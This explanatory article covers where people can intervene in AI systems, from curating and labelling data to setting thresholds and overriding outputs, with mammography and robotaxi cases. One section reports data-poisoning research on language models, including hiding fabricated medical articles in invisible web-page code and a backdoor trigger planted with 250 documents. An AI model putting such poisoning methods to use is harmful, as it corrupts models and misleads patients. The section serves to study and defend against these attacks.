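# Human intervention points in AI systems: curating data, reviewing outputs and overriding decisions

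## At which points in an AI system's life can a person intervene?

A human intervention point is a stage in the life of an artificial intelligence (AI) system at which a person can change what the system does. Before deployment, people choose the examples the system learns from, the goal it serves and the conditions under which it may run. During use, a person can check a result, replace it or switch the system off. Engineers have studied the human operators of automated machinery for decades under the name of supervisory control, and *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) describes how the idea passed into computing and machine learning. The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems.

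Two AI systems serve as running examples. One reads mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen women for breast cancer, and the other drives a robotaxi, a taxi without a human driver.

### How people make and use a learning system

A learning system gets its behaviour from examples. To detect tumours, a computer works out the pattern from many thousands of past mammograms collected by engineers, rather than following a rule someone has written. A robotaxi learns from recordings made by cameras and other sensors on cars. The people who collect the examples can add or leave out particular kinds, such as images from an older X-ray machine or recordings of streets under snow.

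An example usually carries a label, the answer that the system should give. A worker can label a pedestrian in a street scene in seconds by drawing a box round the shape, but the true label of a mammogram may take years to emerge, because a cancer missed on the image can surface long afterwards. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI on images of 115,973 women from five British screening services, and counted every cancer that came to light within 39 months. The AI flagged 54.1% of these cancers, against 43.7% for the first human reader. When the team counted only the cancers that screening itself had found, the same software's figure rose to 91.3%.

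Developers also set the target, which is what they train the system to predict or achieve. For the mammogram reader, this is the likelihood of cancer. A robotaxi needs several targets, such as where a cyclist will be in two seconds and which path avoids her while getting the passenger home. Developers can also limit the cases a system handles. Google's system does not handle mammograms from women with breast implants, or examinations with missing views. A robotaxi company restricts its cars to certain streets, speeds and weather, which together make up the operating domain.

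During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers come close to the labels. People can stop the training, change its settings or start over. They then test the program on examples not used in training. Kelly and colleagues, for instance, replaced any woman whose images had already been used to train or test the AI. If the program does poorly on the test, the developers return to an earlier stage.

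An AI system that reads mammograms gives each examination a score, and somebody has to set the threshold above which a score counts. The commercial system Transpara gives a raw score from 0 to 98 and then a risk grade from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations in each grade, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. With a lower threshold, screening catches more cancers but also calls back more healthy women for further tests. A robotaxi has similar thresholds for how likely an obstacle must be before the car brakes. If engineers set one too low, the car stops for harmless objects such as plastic bags. Developers often choose the threshold themselves, but they need local data to choose well. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 past cases from each screening centre to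 pick that centre's threshold, and advised that it would do the same before any clinical use.

People with authority must approve a system before its release. For a robotaxi, the company must approve it and, in most places, so must a public body. For the AI mammogram reader, a regulator clears the product and a health service then decides how to use it, which can matter just as much. Britain's screening programme requires two human readers for every woman, so a hospital there cannot replace one of them with software until the programme changes its rules. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial in which the AI instead sorted the examinations, so that two radiologists read the high-risk ones and one radiologist read the rest.

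Once the system is in use, a radiologist can disagree with its assessment of a particular patient, and a robotaxi company's staff can stop one car or the whole fleet. Developers can also update the system by retraining it on new examples or by changing only its decision threshold.

The same seven kinds of act recur in both cases, though the time they allow differs by orders of magnitude.

| Intervention point | Who acts | Time available | Decisions affected | Can people undo it? |
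|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing data | Developers, labellers, hospitals or fleets that supply records | Months to years | Every later one | Only by retraining |
| Setting the target and limits | Developers, with clinicians or operators | Weeks to months | Every later one | Limits and thresholds quickly; the target only by retraining |
| Approving release | Regulators, health services, transport authorities | Months | Every one at the approved sites | Yes, by withdrawal, but earlier results stand |
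| Reviewing outputs | Radiologist; driver who watches the road | Seconds to minutes for a mammogram; moments on the road | One | Yes, a second person can look again, if time allows |
| Overriding or vetoing | Radiologist; driver | As for review | One | Often in screening, at a later check; seldom on the road |
| Stopping the system | Driver or fleet staff; hospital | Seconds in a car; hours or days in a clinic | All until restart | Yes, by restarting, but not the effects of the stop |
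| Correcting it afterwards | Developers, with reports from users | Days for a threshold; months for retraining | Every later one, no earlier one | Yes, by restoring the old version |

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on a commercial AI that ran alongside the two usual human readers for 10,889 women in Aberdeen. When the AI suggested a recall and the readers had not, people reviewed the case again. Of these 1,345 reviews, 63% took 30 seconds or less.

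Each look was an output review, meaning that a person checked a result. In 1,290 of the cases, the reviewers decided against recall. Those were overrides, because a person replaced one decision ("recall") with another ("no recall"). A veto blocks a decision without replacing it. For example, a driver who refuses a lane change that the car proposes has vetoed it, because the car stays in its lane and nobody has ordered a different manoeuvre.

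### In the loop, on the loop and in command

*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, describes three arrangements for human oversight. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. A human on the loop can intervene during the system's design and monitors it in operation. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides whether, when and how to use it.

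The group added that the first arrangement is in many cases neither possible nor desirable, as with parking a car. Herrmann (2026) estimates in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that a person parking by hand checks and corrects every 100 to 500 milliseconds. Nobody could approve a computer's steering at that rate.

The first two terms also have narrower meanings, which are more useful for working out who can still prevent a particular mistake. With a human in the loop, a decision takes effect only after a person has acted on it. For example, a recall letter goes out only after a reader agrees. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, like the driver of a car that steers itself along a motorway. A hospital manager who rules that the AI will not read first-time screenings is in command,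 even if they never look at a mammogram.

Much of the literature uses "in the loop" far more loosely. Rahwan includes the workers who label training data. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) applies the term from data collection through training to use. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any assigned role with authority over the system during its life. This broader use is a fair reminder that people shape these systems early. But it covers both a labeller who finished work two years ago and a radiologist reading a patient's scan today, even though only the radiologist can still act on that patient's case.

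Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that in many systems called "human in the loop", the person makes the decision and the software only advises. In their example, a physician is about to give a patient oral steroids for a knee injury, and an AI points out that the patient has diabetes. They would call this "AI in the loop" and would judge it more by what happens to patients than by the software's accuracy. The Aberdeen arrangement fits their description well, since people there made every recall decision.

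### Who drives at levels 2, 3 and 4

For cars, the standard vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering society. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The three in the middle of the argument about human control are these:

- **Level 2, partial automation.** The car steers and controls its speed at the same time, and the driver supervises throughout. The driver must be ready to take control with or without a warning, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of automation* puts it.
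- **Level 3, conditional automation.** The system does all of the driving within its operating domain and watches the road itself. The person in the seat must respond when the system issues a request to intervene, which SAE's *Automated driving* defines as a notice to begin or resume driving promptly.
- **Level 4, high automation.** The system does all of the driving within its domain and copes even if no person responds to such a request, in the SAE wording that Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* reproduces. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat belongs here.

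The level 2 driver is on the loop all the time. The level 3 user may look away but is still the fallback. At level 4 the car needs nobody on board to keep it safe, though people elsewhere may help it. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) reports that SAE's 2021 revision separates two kinds of remote help. In remote assistance, a person tells a stuck vehicle where to go and the vehicle continues to drive itself. In remote driving, the person takes over the whole driving task.

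These levels describe the role that a designer expects of each party, not what people actually do. SAE gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on. He still has the role of driver, even while he neglects it. A car can therefore meet the definition of level 2 even if its drivers habitually look at their phones.

### Upstream and downstream

An upstream choice affects every later case, but people must make it without seeing those cases. In a downstream check, a person can see the case, but their decision affects only that one. The Aberdeen evaluation included both kinds of intervention for the same group of women. The downstream reviewers looked at 1,345 flagged examinations, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. In just over half of the cases they dismissed, they compared the image with the woman's earlier mammograms and saw no notable change.

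The threshold for the extra check is chosen earlier in the process. The vendor had fixed four options in advance, and the team used the second strictest. De Vries and colleagues calculated that the strictest would have added 4% to the readers' workload instead of 6% and raised recalls by 9.3% instead of 11.3%, but would have missed one of the 11 cancers. Whoever chooses the threshold makes that choice for thousands of women at once, and cannot know which of them has a cancer that the stricter setting would miss.

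*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies up to 2025, argues that the effects of AI on screening depend on how people set it up and use it, though reviews and trials sometimes report these effects as if they came from the software itself. Recalls fell by 20% with AI in a Danish programme and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. The review attributes such differences to where people set the threshold and how they settled disagreements. It calls the saving in workload "a configuration parameter, not a property of the technology".

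The contrast is harder to apply when somebody changes a threshold during use, as Kelly and colleagues did in London. They ran Google's AI at 12 screening sites without showing its results to the women's own readers, using thresholds they had derived from older data, mostly from 2016. After about two weeks, the AI was marking 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service, where the first human reader recalled 3.8%, and 12.3% at the other, where the first reader recalled 5.3%. The team had aimed for a gap of no more than two percentage points. They raised both thresholds without changing the trained program, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, with the human readers at 4.7% in both places.

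Changing the cut-off was a downstream intervention because the system was already running. It also had an upstream effect, since it altered the result for any later woman whose score fell between the old cut-off and the new. The team had data from 3,678 real cases at the same sites, which no one had when the thresholds were first chosen, but they knew only the recall rate, not the patients' outcomes. Nobody could yet say which of the women had a cancer that would show up later, so the team had to use the recall rate as a substitute for accuracy.

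The repair was only partly successful, as the second service still missed the two-point goal by a wide margin. The threshold also can't explain the whole change, because the human readers' rates moved over the same weeks even though no threshold applied to them, and the mix of women varied a good deal from week to week. The equipment caused part of the original problem. In the team's earlier data, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women on a newer model of X-ray machine and 6.3% on an older one from the same maker. One solution is to set a separate threshold for each type of machine, which cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*. Kelly and colleagues expect threshold changes to make up for moderate shifts of this kind, but think large changes in imaging may require retraining.

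An adjustment like this also needs permission. In Aberdeen, the vendor recommended recalibrating the AI before the evaluation began. The software allowed this, but the team could not do it because of governance constraints and a lack of time. They used thresholds from older data from the same site, and the AI suggested recall for 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in the earlier study.

Two frameworks make room for these middle cases. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting the report on one patient, from systemic oversight, in which somebody watches results in bulk and recalibrates or retrains the system. They add a compliance layer, where a hospital officer might order the retraining. On this scheme the London team were doing systemic oversight. Herrmann grades interventions by the mental effort they demand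 of the user. Changing a threshold for the current case, for example, takes less planning than changing it for certain types of future case. He counts only temporary changes as interventions and calls permanent ones reconfigurations. He compares an intervention to turning the knob on an office coffee machine, which should alter one cup and leave the next person's coffee alone. His scheme comes from analysis and not from observing users, but it separates when a person acts from how far the effects reach, a distinction that the words "upstream" and "downstream" leave vague.

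A person who means to override a system for a few seconds can accidentally leave it disabled. Herrmann describes truck drivers who switch off the automatic brake assistant near motorway entrances, where cars cutting in trigger unwanted braking. Some forget to switch it back on, so it stays off for the rest of the journey. He therefore proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a fixed time and then restores it.

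## What can people control by choosing and labelling the data?

Data curation means selecting, labelling, checking and removing the examples a system learns from. It is the earliest point where people can intervene. People first decide which cases to include and write labelling rules. They then label the cases, settle disagreements, remove bad data and test the trained system on subgroups.

### From an archive to a labelled collection

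A system learns little about patients or streets that its examples leave out. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, trained a program to grade retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can lead to loss of sight. They used images from a network of screening clinics, three Indian eye hospitals and a public collection, taken with several makes of camera. That variety makes the program less likely to fail on an unfamiliar camera. But some groups are too rare to cover. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, had to leave pneumonia out of a balanced test set built from 112,120 chest X-rays because the collection held only five positive cases in men of 80 or over.

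Qualified people can label the same image differently because they understand the question differently, and labelling rules prevent this. Under the retinal project's protocol, certain fatty deposits were grounds for referral if they lay within one disc diameter of the centre of the retina (the disc is where the optic nerve leaves the eye), but some specialists used a limit of two disc diameters. The specialists agreed on a single limit when they later discussed the images, but the team had to drop their independent grades for that condition from the analysis.

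Labels may come from a person looking at each image or from existing records. The makers of ChestX-ray14, the public collection that Kale and Bajwa used, extracted its labels from radiologists' written reports. This takes little work, but radiologists may not mention findings that are unimportant for the patient's care. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) describe uneven labelling in a public set of bone and joint X-rays. A radiologist's review found that 92% of the images with a fracture were labelled "abnormal", but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease were. A program trained on these labels learns to treat many worn joints as normal.

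A driving scene may have no single correct path to label. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo had experts score three possible five-second paths through a scene on a scale of 0 to 10. In an emergency, a car might reasonably swerve partly off the road, and a rule that penalised every such path would teach the system to avoid doing so even then.

Removing bad data prevents the system from learning from errors and guesses. Kale and Bajwa deleted 16 records with implausible ages. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* tested a retinal camera in Liberia, and graders first judged whether each image was clear enough to grade. About 12% of the rated training images in the Google project were not fully gradable. But clinics will keep producing blurred photographs, so if developers remove them all, the accuracy they measure applies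 only to clear ones.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two graders agree on 86 of 100 scans, and each marks 20 as diseased. Much of that agreement could be luck, because most of the scans get the label "healthy" from both. If the graders had handed out their labels at random, they would both say "diseased" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the scans and both say "healthy" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68. Cohen's kappa gives the share of the remaining room for agreement that the graders actually filled:

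kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In this example, the two graders agree that 13 scans are diseased and 73 are healthy, and they disagree on the other 14. They agree on fewer than half of the 27 scans that at least one of them calls diseased.

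Kappa depends on how common the disease is. If each grader had marked 50 scans as diseased, the same 86 agreements would give a kappa of 0.72. Comparing kappas from collections with different disease rates is therefore risky. For scales with several steps, such as the five grades of retinopathy, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Krause and colleagues cite earlier studies of retinal grading with kappas from 0.40 to 0.65.

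Two graders who trained in the same clinic may overlook the same sign, so an excellent kappa, which measures their agreement, does not prove that their labels are correct. In mammography, developers can check a label against cancers diagnosed later, as in the British study that followed women for 39 months. But a retinopathy grade describes only what is visible in the photograph, so developers have to rely on expert judgement.

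### Majority vote and adjudication

When graders disagree about an image, a team can take the majority's answer. It can also adjudicate, by having the graders discuss the image until they agree or a senior colleague decides. Krause and colleagues compared voting with discussion by having three retina specialists independently grade 1,813 usable photographs, then review every image they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus. In the consensus grades, 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. Working alone, the specialists had caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of these, and a majority vote caught 88.1%. The vote missed 25 photographs, 22 of which the majority had graded as showing no disease.

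This comparison somewhat favours discussion, because the vote was judged against the discussion's result. But the team could often explain the errors. It also compared the specialists' consensus with a majority vote of three general ophthalmologists and found 193 differences. In 36% of them, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 20% involved artefacts, such as dust on the lens, that can look like disease. The specialists also found ambiguities in the official grading scale and agreed on more precise definitions during their discussions.

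Better labels made it easier to tell whether a change to the program had helped. The team measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one. When they gave the program sharper images, its AUC for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 on the adjudicated labels. It barely changed on the majority labels, so a team with only those labels might have dismissed a real improvement.

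For development, the specialists adjudicated 3,737 images, about 0.22% of the collection. The team used these images to choose the program's settings but trained it on the cheaper, unadjudicated labels. The finished program performed about as well as individual specialists. It is hard to say how much the adjudicated images contributed, because the team also enlarged the training set and changed the program's design.

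Current practice is often simpler. In the Liberian evaluation, two trained optometrists graded every image without seeing each other's grades or the AI's results, and a senior retina specialist decided the cases where they disagreed. This saves the specialist's time, but the specialist never sees an image that both optometrists misjudge in the same way. Having a third person grade the images would add another chance for someone to disagree.

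Many developers do less, or do not say what they did. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets used to test eye-imaging AI. One grader had labelled 17% of them, two graders 26%, and three or more 25%, while the remaining third did not state the number of graders. In some of the single-grader studies, people rechecked only the cases where the AI and the grader disagreed. This biases the result in the AI's favour, because a recheck can turn a disagreement into an agreement, but nobody rechecks the cases where both made the same mistake.

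### Choosing which examples to label

Expert labels are expensive, so developers would like to spend them on the examples that teach the system most. Active learning is a procedure for finding those examples:

1. People label a small starting set, and the developers train a model on it.
2. The model processes the unlabelled examples, and a program ranks them by how uncertain its answers are.
3. People label the most uncertain ones.
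4. The developers add these to the training set, retrain the model and return to step 2 until they reach their target or run out of money.

*Slide-Level Active Learning Reduces Annotation Burden in H&E images* (2026) applies this to microscope slides of tissue, starting with 10 patients and adding 20 in each round. Entropy is a common measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, it is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for "yes". With logarithms to base 2, a scan with p = 0.5 scores the maximum of 1, and a scan with p = 0.98 scores about 0.14. Another method is to train several models and pick the images on which their predictions differ. With either method, many of the highest-ranked images can be near-identical frames from one video, so some programs also select for variety.

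In *How Many Labels Are Enough?*, Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi (2026) estimated how many labels different selection strategies would need to reach a target accuracy on four medical datasets. They fitted a curve to the early part of each training run and read the label count off it.

| Images | Labels needed, random choice | Labels needed, recommended strategy | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal ultrasound | 684 | 435 | 36% |
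| Brain tumour MRI | 1,800 | 895 | 50% |
| Skin lesions | 4,151 | 1,715 | 59% |
| Breast ultrasound | 265 | 209 | 21% |

A poorly chosen strategy can require more labels than choosing images at random. For the fetal scans, one method needed an estimated 2,418 labels, over three times as many as random choice. The saving of up to 82% that Machnio and colleagues report is relative to that method. They propose a pilot phase to find the best strategy in advance, but the pilot also needs labels, and in their experiments it covered up to 30% of the training images. For the fetal scans, 30% is about 2,100 images, several times the 435 that the best strategy was estimated to need. A pilot of that size makes sense only when reaching the target takes far more labels.

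The savings also depend on which form of random selection active learning is compared with. In *nnActive*, Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025) carried out more than 7,500 training runs on four collections of three-dimensional scans, in which people had to outline organs or tumours. Every active learning method they tested beat plain random selection, which does poorly because most of a scan is empty background. But none reliably beat a slightly improved version that ensured a fixed share of the selected patches contained some of the structures to be outlined. *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline*, a 2026 follow-up, reports progress with a newer method on the same benchmark. It includes the improved random versions in its comparison, and plain random selection again comes last.

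The number of images can also understate the labelling work. Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, tested active learning at the chipmaker NVIDIA on images taken from cars, in which labellers draw boxes round pedestrians, cyclists and other objects. Selecting the images on which six models disagreed gave a detection score of 75.3, compared with 73.4 for random selection, but required 4.8 million boxes instead of 3.7 million because it selected more crowded scenes. The selection rule with the highest score, 75.7, required 7.1 million boxes.

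### Searching a fleet's recordings for rare events

Robotaxi companies have plenty of recordings, but hardly anything unusual happens in most of them. Waymo's engineers wrote automatic rules to find the exceptions, such as cars cutting in, construction zones, and animals or furniture on the road. The rules rely on labels that other software had already attached, showing where each object was and how it moved. In one search reported by Xu and colleagues, the rules kept 6,888 of 6,391,012 miles of driving logs, about 0.1%. People then reviewed these and kept about 30% of them, or roughly 0.03% of the original recordings.

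This division of labour makes human review possible, since nobody could watch six million miles of driving. People are still needed, because they rejected more than two-thirds of what the rules had picked. But the reviewers saw only the selected recordings, so the figures show how many false finds the rules produced, not how many dangerous moments they missed in the other 99.9%. A rule can miss an event if the software did not recognise the object involved, or if no engineer thought of that kind of event. Waymo partly makes up for this with a category of difficult scenes that people pick by hand, though no search can find an event that the fleet has never encountered.

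### Subgroups hidden inside a label

A single label can cover cases that differ in important ways. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, and their main example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. They examined a program, trained on ChestX-ray14, that detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it had a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

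About 80% of the pneumothorax images showed a drain, so the good overall result mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The program performed worst on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis can be fatal. To discover this, somebody had to label which images showed a drain, because more labels of the original kind would not have revealed it.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups. First, experts can list the important subgroups in advance and label them in the test set. These labels showed that a hip-fracture program that caught 98.1% of fractures overall caught only 90% of the subtle ones. But experts can list only the groups they think of. Second, a person can look for a pattern in the program's errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, though a rare pattern is easy to miss. Third, software can sort the images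 into clusters and compare their error rates. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the pneumothorax cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On the bone and joint X-rays, the clusters did not usefully separate the groups.

Testing by sex or age is common because hospitals record both, but the recorded attribute may not be the cause of a difference in performance. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) traces much of a gap in pneumothorax detection between men and women to chest drains, which were more common in one sex than the other. When the researchers balanced the test data for drains, the gap was no longer statistically significant. A developer seeing only the gap might have collected more images of the disadvantaged sex, when the program needed more images without drains. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*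 (2026) notes that clinical records often lack details of how an image was made, so sorting by recorded attributes misses failures that depend on those missing details.

The problem persists in newer systems that answer questions about images in words. Kale and Bajwa tested five of these on seven findings, with 432 positive and 432 negative X-rays for each finding. The most accurate model overall, MedGemma-4B, was right 70% of the time but found only 38% of the pneumothoraces. Two others, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, found none. Their overall accuracies of 52% and 53% were barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, but those figures did not show which diagnoses they missed. Both also failed on a second collection, in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax by hand.

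The choice of further training data can make a difference here, but not a predictable one. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Lingshu-7B both started from Qwen and received additional medical training, yet Lingshu found 67% of the pneumothoraces and HuatuoGPT-Vision still found none. Active learning, which selects uncertain cases for labelling, could easily have missed Qwen's weakness. Qwen gave "yes" an average probability of less than 3% on X-rays that did show a pneumothorax, so most of these images would have ranked near the bottom for selection.

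### Text that nobody can read in full

Language models learn from collections of text too large for people to check. A model with 13 billion adjustable numbers, small by current standards, may train on 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 250 words a minute, reading them all non-stop would take a person around 1,500 years. Developers therefore filter the text with software. Because people can't check all of the text, someone can poison it by planting examples that teach the model something false or harmful.

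Alber, Yang and colleagues published the medical experiment that drew the most attention in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, summarises it in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). The team worked with The Pile, a widely used training collection, and chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, the collection contained over 14 million references to these topics. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write convincing medical misinformation, replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one field with it, and trained models on the result. The models gave more false answers on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

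When the team cut the misinformation to 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the answers still contained incorrect information, although even a clean model makes some mistakes. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests, so a developer relying on those tests would not have detected the poisoning. Instruction tuning, a later round of training on example requests and answers, did not fix the problem.

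An attacker could poison a model without access to the developer's computers. NYU Langone, the hospital where the researchers work, describes how someone could hide a fabricated article in the invisible code of a web page, where programs that collect training text could pick it up. The researchers estimated that poisoning a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost less than 100 dollars.

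That estimate assumes that the attacker needs a fixed share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of planted documents can matter more than the share. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If this holds in general, developers cannot protect a model by adding more clean data.

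It may not hold for medical falsehoods, because a false claim about a common drug has to outweigh many true ones, whereas a rare trigger phrase has no competing text. Not every planted document reaches the model, so *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much planted web text survives collection and filtering.

Alber and colleagues also built an automated filter that checks a model's answers after training. It picks out the medical terms in an answer and compares the claims about them with a knowledge graph, a database of verified relationships such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models, but that figure does not measure how many correct answers the filter would flag by mistake. People would also have to update the database as treatments change, though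 that is far less work than reading the training text.

### What the labels cost

Expert time is the main expense in labelling medical data. If a specialist needs one minute per photograph and charges 150 dollars an hour, three independent grades cost 7.50 dollars per image. Grading all 1.67 million retinal images in the Google project this way would cost about 12.5 million dollars and take about 46 years of full-time work. Grading only the 3,737 adjudicated images would cost about 28,000 dollars and take under 190 hours, not counting any discussion. Krause and colleagues considered it prohibitively expensive to have American ophthalmologists relabel the whole collection.

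Active learning can make labellers' work harder, because it sends them the crowded or ambiguous images and leaves out the easy ones. In the NVIDIA experiment, the rule with the highest score nearly doubled the number of boxes, so a labeller paid a flat rate per image would earn much less per hour. Companies often buy training examples from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors.

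Reliable labels can take years to collect. If developers follow women for three years to find the cancers that screening missed, the images they label come from the machines in use three years earlier. Corrections that clinicians make in daily use arrive sooner but have other problems.

Privacy rules limit which scans a developer can collect. Hospitals can work around this with federated learning, which Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI in Radiology*, describe as training a shared model without moving patient data between institutions. But then no one can inspect all the examples together. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, argue that this makes it harder to trace poisoned data to its source, and that privacy law can also hinder the comparisons across patients that might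 reveal an attack. Based on hypothetical scenarios, they estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months. They suggest running several models from different makers in parallel and having clinicians investigate where the answers differ, but nobody has yet validated this defence in a hospital.

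## Who decides what the system aims at and where it may run?

Accurate labels are of little use if they measure the wrong thing. Even with better data, people still have to choose the system's target, the threshold at which it acts and the domain in which it operates.

### Health spending as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide who should get them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial tool at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

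The software took a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, and predicted the patient's total medical spending the following year. The hospital treated this prediction as a measure of need. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment in the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctor, who considered whether it would help them.

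The team compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later spending and health. The program predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost 5,147 dollars a year and White patients 4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

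The gap arose because the health system spent 1,801 dollars less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so the team suggests other causes, such as poor transport, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases. The study did not measure how much each contributed.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real program could match that, because the simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new programs on the same hospital's data, each with a different target.

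| Target | Black patients in the highest-risk 3% | Share of all spending in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from spending to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, which then accounted for less of the spending. Which result is better depends on the programme's purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues call spending a reasonable target, since one aim was to reduce costs, but they note that such programmes mostly work by preventing medical crises and can increase spending on routine care.

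The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together with the researchers, it tried a new target that combined health with spending, keeping the rest of the method the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They planned to build on this in a later version of the product. The 84% describes the scores, though, and doesn't measure how many more sick patients got a place.

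Doctors were already reviewing many of these cases, but their review made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share was 19.2%. If the hospital had enrolled people at random within each score band, it would have been 18.3%, and the team could not statistically distinguish the two figures. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

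A doctor looking at one patient had little chance of noticing the fault, because the score was a sound forecast of spending and nothing in the patient's record would have contradicted it. The problem appears only when somebody compares the health of many Black and White patients with the same score. The hospital also never prompted doctors to consider patients below the 55th percentile, so their review could not help anyone the program had ranked that low.

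### Turning costs into a threshold

Even with the right target, somebody must decide how high a score should be before the system acts. Suppose an AI gives a woman a probability p of having breast cancer. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and count a correct decision as costing nothing. Recalling her has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the recall is a mistake only if she is healthy. Not recalling her has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Recall is therefore the better choice when

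(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides and dividing by the total cost gives the rule:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for recall is a 1/51, or about 2%, chance of cancer. Among 1,000 women who each have a 2% chance, recalling everyone produces 980 false alarms, or 980 units of harm if each false alarm counts as one. Recalling no one misses 20 cancers, or 20 × 50 = 1,000 units. The totals are almost equal because 2% is close to the threshold. If a miss were only 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would rise to about 9%.

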